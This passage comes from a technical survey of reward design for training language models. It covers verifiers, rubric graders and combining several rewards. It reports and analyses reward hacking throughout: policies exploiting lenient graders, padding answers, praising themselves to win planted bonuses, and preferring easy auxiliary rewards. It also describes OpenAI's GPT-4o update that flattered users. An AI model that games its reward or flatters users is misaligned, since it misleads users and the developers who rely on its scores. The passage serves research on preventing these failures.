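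These figures imply that a policy chosen at random from the five solves at most about 39% of the puzzles. This design is fine if a program can pick out the correct solution, but it would be a poor one for a chat model whose user sees only one answer.

### Whether "I don't know" pays

An accuracy reward gives 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks have the same flaw, so developers who compete on them favor models that guess.

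They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. For an answer that has a probability $c$ of being right, the expected score is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above 0 only when $c > t$. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose this mainly for evaluations, but it works as a training reward too. Here is its effect on GRPO's advantages if a model gives eight completions, with two right, four wrong and two saying "I don't know".

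| Completion | Reward, no penalty | Advantage | Reward, 75% threshold | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.26 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −3 | −0.98 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.70 |

Without the penalty, training makes "I don't know" less likely, but training with it makes both correct answers and admissions of uncertainty more likely. Only a third of the attempts were right, so an attempt still does worse on average than abstaining.

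The threshold depends on how the model will be used, since errors that are tolerable in brainstorming would be dangerous in medical advice. The penalty could also do harm early in training, when a model gets most hard problems wrong. If it learns to abstain on all of them, it will stop producing the occasional correct solutions that reinforcement learning could use to improve it.

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and include that in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use

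$$r = z - (q-z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary correctness training made calibration worse, while theirs improved it without reducing accuracy.

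The squared penalty matters because a logarithmic one, though it would also reward honest confidence, could give a deliberately wrong answer a higher reward than a real attempt. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while the model could get 0 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and reporting no confidence in it.

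### New abilities or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether correctness training teaches a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with pass@k. The trained models beat their base models with one sample per problem, but the base models caught up and often solved more problems when given many samples. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, summarizes the finding as showing that this training mainly reweights existing solutions instead of expanding reasoning capacity.

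Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and checked its own work before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did this more often, but responses with self-reflection weren't necessarily more accurate. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's pretraining data included many examples of reasoning and some web pages with answers from OpenAI's models.

A badly matched prompt can also exaggerate the gains. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks before any reinforcement learning. The model averaged 38.2% when they gave it just the question and 0.0% when they used R1-Zero's template. A training run that starts with that template could gain 38 points just by getting the model to work with the template.

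Critics of Yue and colleagues reply that when $k$ is large, a model can get credit for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses include the right one 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the reasoning themselves and found a valid solution to most of the hard problems they checked. Wen and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check the reasoning, and counted a sample only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By that measure, the trained model kept its lead on AIME even with many samples.

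*ProRL* (2025) challenges the claim more directly. Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They report that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. Those failures don't prove that the starting model could never succeed, but a solution that it would need millions of samples to find has no practical use.

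Reweighting can also produce what looks very much like a new ability. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the whole solution about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 99%, the model succeeds 37% of the time, although it has learned no new kind of step. While training R1-Zero, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 training steps, so the KL penalty never tied the model to its original probabilities for long.

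Results from 2026 help explain why models become less varied. Tomihari shows that a model's internal representations of different texts are often similar. In two small models, their average cosine similarity was above 0.6, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. When training rewards a token in one context, part of the update makes that token more likely in other contexts too. Because the model samples the tokens it already favors, this makes it more confident and its outputs less varied. Mahajan and colleagues show that a developer can preserve more variety by rewarding the best of several samples. A trained model's disadvantage at large $k$ therefore comes partly from the objective and is not an unavoidable effect of reinforcement learning.

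The evidence suggests that short training runs on familiar kinds of problems mostly make existing solutions more common. It is less informative about long runs on varied tasks, where small improvements can add up to solutions the base model would almost never write.

### What verifiers get wrong

A verifier checks a proxy for correctness, and even extracting the answer from a response can be difficult. Lambert and colleagues found that models often ignored the required answer format on MATH. Looking for the answer in three ways instead of one sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points. For GSM8K, their verifier took the last number in the response, so it would mark "She has 42 apples left after giving away 8" wrong if the correct answer is 42.

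Random errors like this slow training but don't misdirect it. If a verifier rejects a fraction $a$ of right answers and accepts a fraction $b$ of wrong ones, the expected reward at a success rate of $p$ is

$$(1-a)p + b(1-p) = b + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

With $a$ = 0.1 and $b$ = 0.05, the reward still rises with the success rate, but only 85% as fast. Systematic errors are much worse, because the model can learn to exploit them. A program that handles only the cases in a weak set of tests earns the same reward as one that solves the problem. A later section covers how such reward hacking can affect a model's behavior elsewhere.

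A correct final answer is also weak evidence of sound reasoning. A model can reach the right number through two mistakes that cancel out, and the verifier will reward both. When DeepSeek collected R1's correct answers for fine-tuning, it had to remove reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. For some questions that its rules couldn't check, it had DeepSeek-V3 judge the response against a reference answer. This extends checking to more questions but again relies on a grader that can make mistakes.

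### Effects on ordinary conversation

Training only on checkable tasks did not make R1-Zero good at conversation. It scored 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model from the same base, scored 70.0%. The final R1 reached 87.6%. In January 2025 it tied for first place on Chatbot Arena in a ranking that adjusts for style, such as length and formatting. It still scored 83.3% on IFEval, slightly below DeepSeek-V3's 86.1%.

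Tülu 3 added verifiable rewards to a model that could already chat, and the model's chat quality changed little. The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 33.5% to 34.5% on AlpacaEval 2. Its average on six safety tests fell from 87.2% to 85.5%, mostly because it resisted fewer prompts designed to get around its safety training. DPO had already caused a larger drop, from 93.1% after SFT to 87.2%. On a test that also penalizes refusing harmless requests, the score rose slightly after both stages. The verifiable prompts included nothing about safety, so the reward did not reinforce refusing harmful requests.

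R1 is also better suited in some ways to competition problems than to conversation. Guo and colleagues report that it sometimes reasons for too long about simple questions. Worked examples in the prompt consistently worsen its performance, although they usually help a base model. Its fine-tuning data was mostly single exchanges, which the researchers say may limit its ability to hold longer conversations.

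## Rubrics and model graders for open-ended answers (2025–2026)

Most requests to a chat model have no answer a program can check. DeepSeek went back to learned preference scores for the last part of R1's training, but such a score doesn't show why one answer was preferred to another. A doctor might prefer an answer because its dose is right or because it is easier to read, and a reward model has to learn which from many examples.

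A rubric lists in advance what a good answer should do, often with a weight for each item, and developers usually write a separate one for each prompt. A language model prompted to act as the grader then checks whether an answer meets each item.

### Scoring an answer

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man in the first four hours. His blood is dangerously acidic, with a base deficit (a measure of the imbalance) of 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per liter. In the reference answer, a full correction is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but the recommended first dose is only about 150 mEq because correcting too fast is risky.

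This table scores two invented answers. Answer A does the calculation and recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation.

| Item (shortened) | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 0.7 | No | Yes |
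| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says the deficit means severe acidosis that calls for caution | 0.3 | No | No |
| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring the risks of fast correction | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | **0.32** | **0.49** |

The score is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight,

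$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets item $k$ and 0 otherwise. Answer A gets 1.7/5.3 and answer B gets 2.6/5.3.

Small changes in the grading or the weights can put the dangerous answer, A, ahead. The fourth item asks for two things, and a lenient grader might give A credit for the first alone, raising its score to 0.45. The dataset also lists a second set of weights, from 5 down to −1 for the pitfall. With those weights and the lenient grader, A scores 10/21 and the other answer scores 9/21.

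One fix is to add a veto item, which sets the whole reward to zero if the answer fails it. A veto on unsafe doses would give A zero, however good its arithmetic. But if the grader applies the veto by mistake, a good answer also gets zero.

The developer can instead give the grader the whole rubric and ask for one overall mark from 1 to 10. The grader can then treat the 780 mEq dose as disqualifying even if nobody has chosen the right weight for it. However, the developer can't see how the grader weighted the items.

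### What Rubrics as Rewards found

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a data-labeling company, built two datasets of about 20,000 prompts each, one medical and one scientific. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and the rubrics averaged 7.5 items each. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

In their main baseline, the same grader marked each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Adding the rubric while still asking for one overall mark produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The overall mark did better than the weighted sum, and rubrics written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of generic items, such as being concise.

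Gunjal and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
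| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the grader a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric written without a reference did about as well as a reference alone. Much of the benefit therefore comes from giving the grader expert knowledge in some form.

The details of the rubric mattered less. Leaving out the pitfalls did not change the score, and removing the labels that marked items as essential or optional raised it from 37.2% to 38.8%.

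GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench results, so some of the gain may come from answers that suit this grader. GPQA mostly avoids this problem because it has an answer key, but the gain there was much smaller.

### Models that grade themselves

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used its 2025 model Kimi K2 to grade K2's own answers. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), Moonshot first fine-tuned the model on preference data to act as a judge. One instance of K2 then wrote answers, and another compared them in pairs against several rubrics. A tutorial from the cloud company DigitalOcean lists the core values as clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity. It also mentions rules against opening with praise and against justification, both of which could make an answer look better to a grader without improving it.

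Moonshot also kept refining the grader with results from tasks that a program could check, according to centron's *Kimi K2 Post-Training*. The grader therefore learns partly from verified answers, though skill at judging mathematics may not carry over to judging essays. K2's overall performance doesn't show how much the self-grading helped, because Moonshot also used a new pretraining optimizer and a large set of synthetic tool-use tasks.

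*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) tests this more directly, on agent tasks whose outcomes a program can verify. A 4-billion-parameter model that wrote and scored its own rubric for each subtask succeeded 72.3% of the time. Using the much larger Kimi for both jobs gave 73.1%, a difference within the noise between runs. Training the small model to write rubrics that matched verified outcomes raised its success rate to 74.8%. Self-grading can therefore work well when there are real outcomes to correct it, but there usually aren't any for open-ended questions.

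### Researching and revising the rubric

A model that writes a rubric from memory tends to list generic qualities such as clarity and miss the facts that matter. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a model research each question before writing its rubric. The model searched over several rounds for relevant facts, constraints and common mistakes, then turned them into separate yes-or-no items. The reward was the unweighted share of items an answer met.

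Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,000 prompts raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.6 to 60.0 with the benchmarks' own rubrics, 60.5 with rubrics from GPT-5 and 61.6 with rubrics from Gemini. The main comparison leaves out rubrics that GPT-5 and Gemini wrote without searching, so it doesn't show how much the research itself helped.

The best length for a rubric depended on the task. On research tasks, rubrics with 40 to 50 items scored higher than rubrics with 5 to 8 items (50.6 versus 48.7). On expert reasoning questions, the shorter rubrics scored higher (72.8 versus 69.0).

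Mei and colleagues also had the model write its own rubrics and train on them, then repeat the process. After three rounds, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 61.2. With a 30-billion-parameter model, they kept going to see when the process would fail. Its score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training broke down completely in the fifth.

A warning appeared earlier. The share of rewards at or near 0 or 1 was 5% in the second round and 20% in the third. If $P_n$ is this share in round $n$, the researchers' rule is to stop when

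$$P_n > \max(0.15,\ 2P_{n-1}),$$

which would have ended training at round three. The rule fits the two larger models they tested, but they chose it with those results in hand.

Other 2026 methods change the rubric while the policy trains. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes EvoRubrics, which trains the policy and the rubric writer together, and AMARIS, which revises rubrics using a stored record of the policy's earlier answers. Revision helps because an item that every completion meets cancels out of GRPO's advantages, as R1-Zero's format reward did, and no longer provides a training signal. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) prompts a model to replace items that apply to nearly every run and to write new ones for failures that no existing item caught.

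### Turning a written specification into criteria

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave. Grading requires more specific criteria, and most of what the companies have disclosed about such criteria concerns safety, as in Constitutional AI, rule-based rewards and safe-completion training. The papers on those methods don't explain how either company scores responses against the rest of its specification, such as guidance on tone, or how much weight it gives each part.

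Outside researchers have published a more explicit method, QA-LIGN. It breaks a constitution into questions and grades each response on them, according to *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

Rubric writers have to decide how specific to make each criterion. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), a company report on a model for office work, gives the example of a memo telling a board which decisions it can approve now and which still need clearance from lawyers. A memo covering only half of this would meet the criterion "a useful forecast update". If the criterion were the exact phrase "sole forecast basis", good memos that use other words would fail. The best criterion is that the memo separates the two kinds of decision, in any wording.

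The company Paper Instruments reports that, in its own tests, training with rubrics like this raised its base model's scores on six benchmarks by an average of 4.1 points.

### How often graders are wrong

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested graders one item at a time. They also work at Scale AI, so some of the strongest evidence against rubric rewards comes from the company that promoted them. Their reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, with F1 scores of 79 to 81 out of 100. The panel is therefore a reasonable substitute for an expert, but its judgments are as open to dispute as an expert's and may contain other errors.

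| Grader | Agrees with panel, medical | Agrees with panel, science | Wrongly gives credit, science | Wrongly denies credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The weaker graders mostly err by giving too much credit, and a policy can learn to exploit this systematic error. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

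Graders can also be too generous to text that sounds like a model wrote it. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested Qwen 3.6-27B on 100 argument critiques that an expert had rated very poor. Qwen gave 29% of the model-written critiques at least 0.9 out of 1, compared with 10% of the human-written ones. After fine-tuning on expert ratings, it scored none that high. The sample was small, and the dataset's makers had used other judge models to select the model-written critiques, which may have favored ones that fool judges. But the improvement also held on reworded critiques, so the grader hadn't just memorized certain phrases.

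### When the policy learns the grader's mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 steps, they took the rubric items for which the policy had just started getting credit and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

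HealthBench scores showed the same difference. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

The most common mistake, a third of the 53,447 cases, was giving full credit to an answer that met only part of an item, as the lenient grader did in the bicarbonate example. Graders also credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted text on the right topic that didn't make the required point. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many. Splitting compound items would remove some of the partial-credit errors, but not the other two kinds.

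In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted such weaknesses to see how a policy finds them. They trained Qwen3-4B with a reward that added 0.5 to any answer with a chosen trait, such as self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. The model's HealthBench score was 42.8 before training. It rose to 47.4 after training without the bonus, but fell to 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

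On an instruction-following dataset, the policy began exploiting a bonus for certain words at about step 116, one for a certain format at step 301, and one for self-praise at step 478. Wang and colleagues found that the policy exploited a bonus sooner when the rewarded trait had appeared more often in good answers early in training. Ordinary training had already made those traits more common, so the policy had more chances to earn the bonus.

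### What the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect grader can check only what the rubric lists. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare a model's answers from before and after training with the strong grader on medical questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without it.

Training raised the panel's rating for completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers got much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The panel consists of language models too, but such judges often favor long answers, so their preference for the shorter ones is more convincing.

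The likely cause is that rubrics mostly reward adding things. In the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed, 90.2% of the weight went to items that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to items that check whether claims are true or that forbid something. During training, the share of items the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Listing the facts an answer needs is much easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong, padded or misleading.

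This also casts doubt on Gunjal and colleagues' finding that pitfall items make no difference. They tested this on HealthBench, where 76% of the weight also rewards answers for including something, so the test could have missed much of the benefit. Developers have tried adding items that penalize known tricks, such as ending an answer by declaring that it meets every requirement, but these items help only with tricks that someone has already noticed.

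### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues tried making the rubric less predictable. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and every 20 steps they used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, to grade the policy on separate benchmarks. On medical questions, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell more than 21 points from its peak. By then, the policy was filling its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

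Their remedy, rubric dropout, leaves out a random 30–50% of the items at each training step. All the completions for a prompt face the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable. If training drops each item with probability $f$, the expected advantage of completion $i$, before any rescaling, is multiplied by $1-f$, and its variance is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,(s_{k,i} - \bar s_k)^2,$$

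where $s_{k,i}$ is 1 if the completion meets item $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\bar s_k$ is the share of the group's completions that meet it.

Suppose two completions each have an advantage of 1 under the full rubric, one from a single item and the other from ten items worth 0.1 each. With $f$ = 0.5, both advantages average 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. A trick that satisfies one item therefore gets a much less reliable reward than a broad improvement does.

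Over steps 400 to 600, dropping half the items raised Claude's average score from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. Peak scores barely changed, so dropping items mainly slows the decline. Yang and colleagues ran each setting once, but saw similar results with two smaller models. Dropping near-duplicate items together worked even better. Dropping each of two near-duplicates independently half the time removes both in only a quarter of steps. Giving more weight to the items on which completions differed most made the decline worse.

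Stopping at the peak would have given a better model than late training with dropout, but finding the peak requires a grader that the policy hasn't learned to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that is easier to get. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less likely the same policy is to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric. In all four of their main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

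Neither method can add an item that the rubric is missing. Claude also graded with rubrics in the dropout experiment, so the higher scores there don't show that the answers were less padded. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's defects before training, and this can be combined with dropout.

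## Adding many rewards together (2025–2026)

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

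According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its chat models on many reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes, including a new reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes click thumbs-up on an answer because it agrees with them, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

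OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment. Its post, published a week after the launch, gives no reward weights and reports no experiment that removed one change at a time. But the explanation is plausible, and simple arithmetic shows how it could happen. Suppose the primary reward puts a frank answer 0.20 ahead of a flattering one, and three changes each raise the flattering answer by 0.08. Any one change leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.12, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04. OpenAI had tested its adjustments individually before combining them, and each had looked beneficial.

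Tests of the combined model didn't catch the problem either. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The test's metrics included thumbs-up clicks, so it partly measured what the update had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said it will treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

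### Nominal and effective weights

A developer who gives two scores equal weight may expect them to matter equally. But training responds only to differences between completions. If completion $i$ gets score $s_{k,i}$ on criterion $k$, and the developer adds the scores with weights $w_k$, its advantage before any rescaling is

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,(s_{k,i} - \bar s_k),$$

where $\bar s_k$ is the group's average on that criterion. The typical size of each term is the weight times the score's standard deviation within the group. A tone score that always falls between 0.7 and 0.8 therefore has little influence, however much weight the developer gives it.

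The mix of prompts also matters because a score affects training only on prompts where it applies and where the completions differ. Here is a rough calculation for three scores, with invented numbers.

| Score | Nominal weight | Spread within a group | Share of prompts where it varies | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.0 | 0.43 | 30% | 0.13 |
| Brevity | 0.5 | 0.50 | 90% | 0.23 |
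| Tone | 1.0 | 0.05 | 100% | 0.05 |

The brevity reward has half the nominal weight of the correctness reward but nearly twice the influence, mostly because the model's answers to many problems are all right or all wrong. Each reward's influence also changes during training. Once every answer is brief, the brevity reward no longer has any influence, as happened with R1-Zero's format reward once every answer followed the format.

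A model can improve at tasks outside its prompt mix. Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI, got better at browsing the web during a training phase with no browsing tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests*.

GRPO complicates the calculation by dividing each group's advantages by the standard deviation of the total reward. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and the model writes eight answers to a hard problem. One is right but long, two are wrong but short, and five are wrong and long. The right answer gets an advantage of +2.62 and the short wrong ones get −0.13 each, as a developer would want.

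If all eight answers had been wrong, their rewards would differ only in brevity. The two short answers would get 0.1 and the other six would get 0. After the division, the short answers would get +1.73 and the rest −0.58, the same values that two right and six wrong answers would get if correctness were the only reward. Lowering the brevity weight to 0.001 would not change these values. At a success rate of 5%, all eight answers are wrong 66% of the time, so on hard problems the model often can learn only brevity from the group.

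Replacing prompts whose answers are all wrong, as DAPO does, would remove these groups only if the filter checks correctness. A filter that removes groups with identical total rewards would keep them, because their short answers score higher.

### Normalizing each score first

The same division can also hide how much better one completion is than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, illustrate this with two completions and two scores worth 0 or 1 each. If one completion earns nothing and the other earns one point, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second completion earns both points, the average and the standard deviation both double, and the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of completions. The earlier examples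 divided by the full number.)

Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalizes each score within the group before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{s_{k,i} - \bar s_k}{\mathrm{std}(s_k)}.$$

A completion that wins on both scores now gets +0.71 for each.

| Points earned by the two completions | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
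| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so they don't grow as the developer adds more scores. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

With equal weights, GDPO can't learn from three completions that each earn one point, two of them on the first criterion and one on the second, although Liu, Dong and colleagues also claim that it can. The normalized scores are +0.58, +0.58 and −1.15 on the first criterion and −0.58, −0.58 and +1.15 on the second, so they add up to zero for each completion.

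Normalizing separately also has a drawback, because it makes every score that varies within a group count equally, apart from the developer's weights. In the example above, the tone score would matter as much as correctness, even though its small differences may be mostly grader noise.

### How well GDPO works

The researchers, most of them at Nvidia, first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. One reward scored the output format as 0 or 1, and the other scored how well the tool calls matched the correct ones, from −3 to 3. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's gains over GRPO were 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format.

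Liu, Dong and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO. Accuracy was 29.3%, but the model never used the correct format. They attribute this to unstable training. Another possible explanation is that the correctness reward had a larger effective weight, since its range was six times as wide as the format reward's.

In the mathematics experiment, a model earned one point for a right answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. With both methods, the models learned to meet the limit within about 100 steps, and correctness fell during those steps. The next table gives the results on AIME 2024, the hardest of the five tests.

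| | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons (five tests on each of three models), less accurate in 4, and tied in 1. Its answers went over the length limit less often in all 15. But all three models were still less accurate on AIME than before training.

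Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. The researchers conclude that when one reward is much easier to earn, a model tends to pursue it first, whatever the weights.

Giving the length point only to right answers worked better. With this rule and GDPO, DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 57.7% on AIME, up from 55.4% before training, and went over the length limit 12.3% of the time. With the same rule and GRPO, it scored 53.3% and went over the limit 29.2% of the time. Changing the weights also had a more predictable effect, because lowering the length weight now steadily increased the share of long answers.

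An experiment on code added a third reward, for programs that run without errors. Models trained with GDPO and GRPO wrote programs that passed about the same share of tests, but fewer of the GDPO programs crashed or failed to compile. On CodeContests, both sets of programs passed 65.6% of tests, and 2.5% of the GDPO programs had these errors, compared with 3.9% for GRPO.

### Why the easier reward wins

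Li and colleagues, in their October 2026 preprint on multi-reward hacking, explain why a model pursues the easier reward. They analyze a single prompt with a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary one, such as brevity. The policy can make a real attempt at the problem or take an easy route, such as writing a short guess. (It can also do something that earns nothing, which training soon eliminates.)

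With either choice, a fraction $\eta$ of answers earn both rewards. Of the remaining answers, the easy route always earns the auxiliary reward, while a real attempt earns the primary reward with probability $p$ and otherwise earns nothing. If the rewards have weights $w_P$ and $w_A$, the expected reward of a real attempt minus that of the easy route is

$$(1-\eta)\,(p\,w_P - w_A).$$

With equal weights, this is negative whenever $p$ and $\eta$ are below 1. Even if 90% of real attempts succeed, the easy route is better because it succeeds every time.

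The theorem extends this to GRPO and covers any rule that treats the two rewards interchangeably and gives a higher score for earning one than for earning neither. Under GRPO's average update, the probability of the easy route approaches 1 from any starting point. In one simulation, the policy began with a 45% chance of making a real attempt and a 5% chance of taking the easy route, with $p$ = 0.9 and $\eta$ = 0.1. Real attempts became more common at first, so a developer who checked only the early results would have seen the model improving, but the probability of the easy route reached 99% after about 10,000 updates.

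This counts as reward hacking only if the developer gives the primary task more weight than it has in the training reward. If the developer's true weights are 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, a real attempt in this simulation is worth 0.83 and the easy route 0.19. If the developer values correctness and brevity equally, the easy route is the right choice and the training worked.

### A weight that is safe only on easy prompts

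The formula also shows what a weight can and can't do. A weighted sum favors real attempts only when

$$p\,w_P > w_A.$$

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, that requires a success rate above 11%. A model trained with these weights would therefore learn to attempt a problem it solves 60% of the time and to guess on one it solves 5% of the time. For the weights to be safe on every prompt, the ratio $w_A/w_P$ has to be below the lowest success rate in the training set. That rate is zero if the model can't solve some of the problems at all.

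This condition is exact for methods that follow the expected reward, including methods that use Dr. GRPO's advantage. GRPO behaves differently because it divides by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues computed the highest safe ratio for the case where no answer can earn both rewards. One GRPO column shows a policy that starts out favoring real attempts, and the other shows one that starts out favoring the easy route.

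| Success rate of real attempts | Expected reward | GRPO, starting with real attempts | GRPO, starting with the easy route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.21 | None tested |

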